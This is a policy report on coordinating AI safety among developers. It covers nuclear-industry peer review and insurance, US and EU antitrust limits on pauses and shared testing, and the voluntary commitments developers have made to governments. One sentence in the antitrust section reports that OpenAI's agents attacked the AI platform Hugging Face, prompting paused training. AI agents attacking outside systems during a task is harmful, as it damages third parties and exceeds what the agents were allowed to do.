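American nuclear companies created a tougher system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A valve had stuck open and the operators had misread what was happening. Something similar had happened at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier without causing a serious accident, but the lesson had not reached the Three Mile Island operators. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to set operating standards and spread such lessons. Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it.

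About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants spends roughly two weeks at a site. They watch people work, examine records and compare the plant with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish its reports, which encourages employees to speak openly, but the federal regulator can read them. INPO has also announced the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. A chief executive whose plant rated poorly then has to face colleagues whose own plants could suffer if that plant had an accident.

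Private criticism did not always work. INPO complained for years about the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, with little result. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its senior managers were responsible, and the company's two top executives soon left. Without a regulator able to close the plant, INPO's complaints might have continued to have little effect.

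Reviewers can miss serious problems too. INPO's visits to Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the earlier valve failure, did not expose the damage that workers found there in 2002. Acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid and left only a thin inner lining.

Even so, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and companies improved their training and equipment. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with.

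### Insurers as enforcers

INPO's judgements also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the plant owners, covers damage to plants and losses from long shutdowns. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal rules require owners to carry more than $1 billion of property insurance for a plant, so they cannot easily ignore the insurer.

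Federal law also makes the owners share liability. If the damage to the public exceeds the responsible company's insurance, every reactor owner must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. So each company has a financial reason to care about safety at plants it does not control.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for the accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that it reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Suppose that skipping some tests saves a developer $20 million a year but raises the annual chance of a $5 billion accident from 0.2 to 1 per cent. The expected damage rises by $40 million. What the developer does depends on how much of that cost it would bear:

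| Situation | Extra cost the developer expects from skipping | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, and it could pay the full $5 billion | $40 million | Tests |
| No insurance, and it could pay only $1 billion | $8 million | Skips |
| Full insurance, and the insurer checks its tests and adjusts the premium | $40 million | Tests |
| Full insurance, and the insurer does not check | Nothing | Skips |

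The third row describes what INPO and the nuclear insurer try to achieve together. INPO gathers the evidence, and the insurer uses it to set premiums. Trout lists further tools, including deductibles, safety research and refusing to insure a company that ignores a safety code. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win customers or settled for superficial compliance checks.

For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks this is unlikely unless the government requires developers to buy the insurance. The insurer would also have to set premiums with no record of AI catastrophes. If it judged two developers by the length of their test reports, for example, it might reward the more careless one. The insurance would also not cover any disaster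 too large for the insurer and its members to pay for together.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

When American utilities founded INPO, most had a monopoly on supplying electricity in their own region, and state officials set their prices. A manager who showed another company how to prevent a shutdown would not lose customers to it. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so an engineer visiting from a rival could take valuable knowledge back.

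INPO survived after many states began allowing power producers to compete in the late 1990s, and plant owners continued to review one another. But one reactor's electricity is the same as another's, and a company cannot use a better safety procedure to take over the market. Competition may therefore damage peer review less than an overlap between safety knowledge and the knowledge that makes a product better does. Where the two overlap, independent reviewers would be safer than reviewers from rival companies, but they would lack some of the practical experience that visiting operators bring to a nuclear plant.

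The nuclear industry also had more reason to cooperate. One meltdown had turned the public against every plant, and another might have closed them all. Trout sees a similar danger for AI developers, whose shared reputation would suffer from an "AI Three Mile Island". But a developer might also expect to gain customers from a rival's accident if the public blamed the company rather than the technology. INPO could also rely on a regulator with the power to shut a plant, and the reactors it reviewed changed slowly. An AI developer might replace its main model several times between reviews held every two years.

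The American chemical industry provides a closer test of self-regulation among competitors. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. In its early years, the programme had no independent inspections or serious penalties. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members had reduced their pollution more slowly. The programme later introduced outside certification.

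## Antitrust law on coordination through a third party

Competitors can lawfully share a safety programme, as American chemical companies have done through their trade association. But antitrust law forbids some agreements between competitors, and American courts have repeatedly found such agreements among companies that dealt mainly with a third party. Avoiding direct talks gives AI developers fewer chances to discuss prices or release dates but does not protect them from liability.

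### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Suppose AI companies illegally agreed to a slowdown that made a chatbot subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million customers for a year. Those customers would lose $240 million and could claim $720 million, and they could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

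Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiffs must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing quality. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked as well. Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, which are illegal per se. Companies cannot defend these by pointing to their benefits.

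An agreement to pause AI development could be illegal per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a 1984 Supreme Court decision on televised college football, in which the Court said that limits on output are ordinarily condemned per se. The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist without some common rules, but still struck down the limit on televised games. AI developers would find it harder to qualify for this exception, since each can build a model without its rivals' cooperation.

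Neither test applies unless there is an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers sued regional telephone companies for staying out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said that entering a rival's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons for staying away. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement. Similar behaviour is not enough, even if each company expects the others to behave the same way.

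Matched steps are therefore lawful if each developer decides alone. But courts give parallel behaviour more weight as evidence of an agreement when it would have hurt a company acting by itself, as most costly safety rules would. If a developer says that testing for longer would put it at a disadvantage unless its rivals did the same, and they all then extend their testing at the same time, a court may ask how it knew the others would. This does not prove an agreement, but it makes any messages between the companies more damaging.

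### When a go-between connects competitors

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the hub is usually a large customer or supplier, and the spokes are the competitors that deal with it. Lawyers call the understanding among the competitors the rim, and without it there are only separate deals with the same company.

The Supreme Court found an agreement among competitors in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), although there was no evidence that they had spoken to one another. The manager of a dominant Texas cinema chain had sent the same letter to eight film distributors. He asked them to stop other cinemas from charging less than 25 cents for later runs of their films or showing those films in double bills. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew that the others had received it. They largely complied. The Court inferred an agreement because the change was sudden and a distributor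 that complied alone would have risked losing business.

Toys "R" Us carried promises between competing toy manufacturers. In the early 1990s it sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States, but warehouse clubs such as Costco were undercutting its prices. It asked manufacturers to restrict what they sold to the clubs. The manufacturers did not want to lose sales to one another, so Toys "R" Us told each that its rivals would restrict their sales too if it agreed. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld a finding of conspiracy.

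Apple negotiated separately with the largest American book publishers before it launched the iPad in 2010. The publishers disliked Amazon's price of $9.99 for many new e-books. Apple offered them similar contracts that let them set the prices and let Apple match any lower price elsewhere. It also kept them informed about how many others were signing. Five publishers signed, and many of those e-books soon cost $12.99 or $14.99. An appeals court ruled against Apple in 2015, with one judge dissenting, and Apple paid $450 million under a settlement.

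Rivals do not form a conspiracy merely by dealing with the same company. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a case against the retailer Guitar Center and several instrument makers. Guitar Center had pressed each maker to adopt a policy against advertising low prices, and they had all attended the same trade association's meetings. The court found that each maker had reason to please such a large customer whatever its rivals did.

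Parts of the proxy negotiation described earlier look more like the Toys "R" Us case than the Guitar Center one. A mediator who tells developer A that B and C will test for three weeks if A does passes on the same kind of assurance that Toys "R" Us did. A trustee who then publishes all three signatures together creates written proof of an agreement. Felstead similarly notes that the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help to prove that the companies agreed to it.

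A developer that relies on a mediator should therefore assume that a court will find an agreement, and choose terms it could defend. The film distributors, toy makers and publishers had agreed to restrict cheaper sales. A shared test for dangerous behaviour in AI models might have a better justification than those restrictions did.

### Safety as a defence

Developers cannot justify an agreement that limits competition by arguing that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, because it thought that competition on price would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

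Developers would instead have to show that their rule improves competition. They might argue that a common test lets customers compare models, or makes the models reliable enough for more companies to buy. Customers could reply that developers can publish their test results without also agreeing to wait three weeks. The developers would then need evidence that the wait was necessary, for example because some faults appear only after long testing.

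This argument is harder to make for a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, since most of the people it protects are not the developers' customers. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward carefully monitored pauses for this reason. An unnamed specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts, partly because of the engineers' case, that courts can weigh such benefits against lost competition. No court has ruled on this question for AI.

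A standards body can give a safety rule a stronger basis, but only if competitors do not control the result. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states and cities copied into law. Steel pipe makers, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

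Allied argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1988 because the association was a private body and some of its members had a financial interest in the outcome. In a 1982 case, the Court had held a standards body itself liable after volunteers linked to one manufacturer used the body's authority to suggest that a competitor's boiler part was unsafe.

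A body dominated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do similar harm to a company that lets anyone download its models. For example, it might require developers to monitor every user, which such a company cannot do. To reduce the risk, the body could include independent experts and smaller developers, publish its evidence, and accept other methods that achieve the same level of safety.

### Four acts, from safest to riskiest

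Publishing one's own policy is usually lawful. A developer can announce that it will test every new model for three weeks, and its rivals can copy the policy. The developer takes a greater risk if it says what it will do in return for a rival's cooperation. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors that his company was ready to end a price war but would resume it if its rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude. The FTC did not have to prove that the rival had accepted, because it relied on a broader law that private plaintiffs cannot use.

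According to Felstead, Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This statement has the same conditional form as the Valassis statement, although it concerns safety rather than prices. A developer could reduce the antitrust risk by basing its conditions on danger rather than on what its rivals do, for example by promising to pause if its own model fails a test.

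Adopting an outside standard is also fairly safe if each company makes its own decision, though it can still draw an investigation. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet vehicle emission limits stricter than the federal government wanted. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had broken antitrust law and closed the case in February 2020 without taking action. AI developers would face more risk if they promised one another to adopt a standard, or if none of them had to follow it until the others signed.

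Encouragement from officials does not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 oil companies accused of raising petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their conduct. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions because those officials had no power to grant immunity. The president's support alone would likewise not protect the companies that signed the White House accord if they used the accord to restrict competition.

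Whether an intermediary may lawfully share information depends largely on how much the information reveals about each company's plans. In 1919 hardwood mills sent detailed reports of their sales, stocks and production to a statistician, who circulated the figures and warned against producing too much. The Supreme Court found this illegal in 1921. In 1925 it allowed makers of maple flooring to exchange average costs and figures on past sales through their trade association. An AI intermediary could similarly warn developers about a method of defeating safety filters without revealing when any of them will release its next model.

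Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a more recent example, a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical details such as the signature of an attack. By analogy, developers could probably share incident reports and weaknesses in their models, but a company's capabilities and release dates are more sensitive. A failed test can reveal both kinds of information. If developer B reports that its unreleased model can help design a biological weapon, its rivals learn about a hazard and about how advanced the model is.

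Combining results can hide whose model failed, but only if there are enough companies. Until 2023 the Justice Department considered health-care surveys safe under antitrust law if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and every published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter. Frontier developers could barely meet this standard, and three-month-old results might describe models they had already replaced. Using software to combine the data does not change the basic problem. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two recent appeals court decisions on pricing software depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

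Agreeing to slow development is the legally riskiest of the four. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, the developers make a formal agreement with each other, which Felstead considers a significant risk because a court could condemn it per se. He finds the version in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop other companies' work, so the separate contracts would operate much like a shared restriction. The developers could stress that the auditor is independent and that each pause responds to a specific danger. Plaintiffs could reply that each developer signed because it knew the others would, as in the Texas cinema case.

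### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreement to slow development makes their subscriptions less valuable.

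The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and called on the government to support a global effort. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

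CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is essentially the engineers' case applied to AI. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

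The plaintiffs also use the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a waiver, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan explains that the complaint presents the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. If courts accepted this reasoning, companies would have a reason not to ask publicly whether a plan was lawful.

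The case differs from *Twombly* because the executives publicly said that they agreed. But they may have agreed only that slower development would be a good idea, and a court would ask whether they also committed to act. An agreement to admit outside evaluators would not by itself limit anyone's output. OpenAI also has a reason for slowing down that does not depend on its rivals. According to Holland & Knight, it had already paused some training and slowed other work after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

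The plaintiffs would also have to prove that the agreement harmed them. They would need to estimate how good the models would have become without it, and whether subscribers would have received the improvements. Company records of the private talks could help them if they showed that the participants had discussed development speeds. If the records showed only discussions of tests and incidents, the companies would have a much stronger defence.

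In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and take its part to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This procedural decision did not settle whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

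### Guidance and legal protection

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, voted against the withdrawal as a commissioner. The guidelines would have given frontier developers limited assurance, because their main safe zone applied only to collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market and did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

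In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and his department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. The agencies appear not to have issued replacement guidelines by mid-November, when antitrust specialists were still calling for guidance.

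Developers could seek protection in several ways:

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, and single instead of triple damages if the companies notify the agencies | It does not cover most restrictions on a member's other research |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan | Customers and state governments can still sue |
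| New agency guidelines | Companies learn how the agencies interpret the law | Courts can disagree, and a later administration can withdraw them |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in court for companies that follow a plan supervised by the government | The government must decide that national defence requires the plan |
| New exemption from Congress | Protection from government and private lawsuits, within the limits Congress sets | Companies could use a broad exemption to suppress competition |
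| Law requiring safety measures | Companies that obey it are not conspiring | Congress has to choose the measures |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act suits a joint project to develop safety tests. It would do little for a pause, because a pause restricts each member's own research. The Act also gives some protection to standards bodies that follow fair procedures, but not to the companies taking part. Business review letters could suit an intermediary with a precise plan for sharing test results, if the Justice Department answered quickly enough. In 2020 the department promised to answer requests about urgent pandemic projects within a week of receiving the necessary information.

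Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for testing and incident reports, but not for an agreement on the speed of development, because a letter from the Justice Department could not stop subscribers from suing over it.

### The dispute over an exemption

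Huamani quotes Amodei as saying that the government should mediate or "at least enable" safety discussions between companies, and that it would need to issue a narrow waiver for some of those discussions. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Other requests seem to have gone further than Amodei's. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

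Ferguson told an audience in September that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies were trying to keep out competitors. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, reports that Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity. His suspicion of the combination makes sense, because newcomers could catch up if only the established developers agreed to slow down. A cartel would therefore need to slow the newcomers too, and a regulation based on the incumbents' own standard could do that.

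Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has also ruled out an exemption for such powerful companies. Two former Biden administration officials oppose one too. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, says existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

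Kanter's argument is less reassuring to a company that has to predict what a court will consider legitimate. Private plaintiffs and state governments can sue even if federal officials approve of a plan, and the subscribers in *Buist* sued within a week of Amodei's essay. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to avoid even useful cooperation. For this reason, Felstead wants a narrow legal mechanism with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

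Most of the specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One said industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it as the technology changes, and a third wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents, so their answers show the range of arguments better than the balance of expert opinion.

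A narrow waiver could cover talks about incidents, tests and security but exclude prices, customers and release dates. It could also require an official to attend, let newcomers take part, and expire after a few years. Congress used some of these ideas in 2015, when it exempted the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law for about ten years. Such a waiver would make an intermediary's work easier but would not authorise a common pause. A law setting out when every developer must pause would be safer than an exemption that let the largest developers decide, because it would also bind the holdouts.

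### European rules

An American waiver would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Companies can defend a restriction if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rule up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

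The European Commission's guidelines are fairly favourable to standards that anyone can help write and no company has to follow. But a common standard can be an agreement to do no more than the minimum. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could reduce the risk of a similar case by stating that their standard is a minimum and that each company may test for longer.

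Under European law, the Commission can also fine the intermediary. The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand organised meetings and handled confidential data for a cartel of makers of plastic additives. The Commission fined it €348,000, although it sold none of the additives, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2015.

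## Safety promises AI developers have made separately to governments

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly asked AI developers for safety promises. Each company gives its word to a government or another convener rather than to its rivals, so these promises are parallel undertakings. The table shows which of six large American developers signed the five main texts:

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris declaration, 2026 |
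|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Google** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Microsoft** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Meta** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **xAI** | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes | No |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five. Strictness does not fully explain the missing signatures. Meta refused the EU code, the most demanding text, but three of the six developers did not sign even the Paris declaration, which is not binding. Who asks may matter as much as the terms, since Google, Meta and xAI signed when the American president asked but not when the French president did.

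### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made the same eight promises to the Biden administration. They would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They would also label AI-generated audio and images, report their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

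The July and September 2023 groups made slightly different promises. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the promises did not cover. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The administration set up no monitoring or penalties. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess compliance independently. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

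The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this promise as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which caps the average at about 21 per cent.

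These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its model weights well but said nothing publicly about it scored zero, although only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produced either.

The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the first group's business already fitting the promises better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also scored higher than other companies, but this is almost the same comparison because six of the first seven signatories are members.

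The promises to the Biden administration were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, but the administration lost power before that happened. After the November 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises under Donald Trump. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody released the companies from their promises, but the new administration had little interest in holding them to those promises.

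### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments collected promises from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The 20 companies included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. In it, the company would define what level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

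The companies accepted a common procedure, and each then wrote its own thresholds. This let them avoid the hardest part of setting a standard, which is agreeing on its content. By late 2025, twelve had published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider", which left the company free to decide whether to pause.

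Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is a conditional commitment in reverse, because it lets a company be less careful if its rivals are less careful. If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards.

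More encouragingly, a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. On governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, it would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20. A mediator seeking a common text could start with those practices, since at least one competitor has already accepted each. Companies might still resist, because the same clause could be much more burdensome for Meta than for Anthropic.

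Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise, and a company's practice could be better or worse. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also assesses conduct in its AI Safety Index. The highest grade among the eight companies in the December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic is at or near the top of all three assessments, but all three reward companies for publishing more, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

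### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

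Independent experts drafted the code, much as the chairmen drafted text at the Law of the Sea conference. The experts published three drafts, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on them, but no company could block the final text.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Letting companies sign chapters separately probably secured xAI's safety promise, since xAI might have rejected an all-or-nothing code because of its copyright chapter.

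Both companies are still bound by the Act despite refusing, and Meta must show by other means that it meets the requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A company that refuses to sign the code therefore loses a convenient way to prove compliance with the law. No regulator can enforce the other four texts.

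### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed its June 2026 order on frontier AI, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also promised that an internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an external auditor or evaluator would check it independently, and an independent board committee would receive both sets of reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. These steps do not limit what a company may build or how fast.

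The Accord's wording helps explain how Meta could sign it while rejecting industry-wide coordination. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Meta's own position. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step". But the signatories also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, so Meta has accepted some joint safety work at the government's invitation.

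Trump described the Accord as "morally binding", and it contains no penalties. Some of its measures were things the companies already did or had promised before, as Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* points out. At first it had no deadlines either. Officials and the six companies set some on 3 December, according to CNA:

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
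|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the external auditor and announced a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance, which they only "aim" to do |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether Meta has an auditor. They are less useful for judging the quality of the audit. The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The standards are also internal, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different sets of rules. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so OpenAI would not learn from Google's audit whether Google was being careful unless Google published it.

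### Paris and Dumfries House

French president Emmanuel Macron sought a broader set of promises at a meeting on 9 November 2026 with about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, which may explain the extra governments but not the missing company. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed.

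The Paris declaration covers more than the Accord does. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of results in a standard format, and early warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, even while training it or using it only internally.

The details are weaker. The signatories promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators little access today could argue that it need not give more. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this requires nothing yet in a country that has no such standards.

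Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it had no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the text itself. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, he argues that it will never work without regulators to follow it up, citing the failure of earlier voluntary standards. The compliance studies give this view some support, though they found partial compliance rather than none.

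The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are even less demanding. In September, King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes how the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on international relations, then ran confidential discussions to draft a text. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the launch at Buckingham Palace.

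No company formally signed the ten principles, and they include no reporting or enforcement, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026). Royal sources cited the companies' help with drafting and attendance at the reception as proof of support. It is therefore unclear what the companies that attended have promised.

Of these texts, this one came closest to the mediation described in earlier sections, because its convener had prestige but no power and the drafting was private. Andrew Rogoyski, an AI specialist at the University of Surrey, suggests in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* that Britain could play this role partly because it is not competing with the United States and China for leadership in AI. The result shows how broad wording can help a text win wide support. One principle, quoted by The National, is that developers and deployers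 "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A company could accept this and still dispute its share of responsibility for any particular accident.

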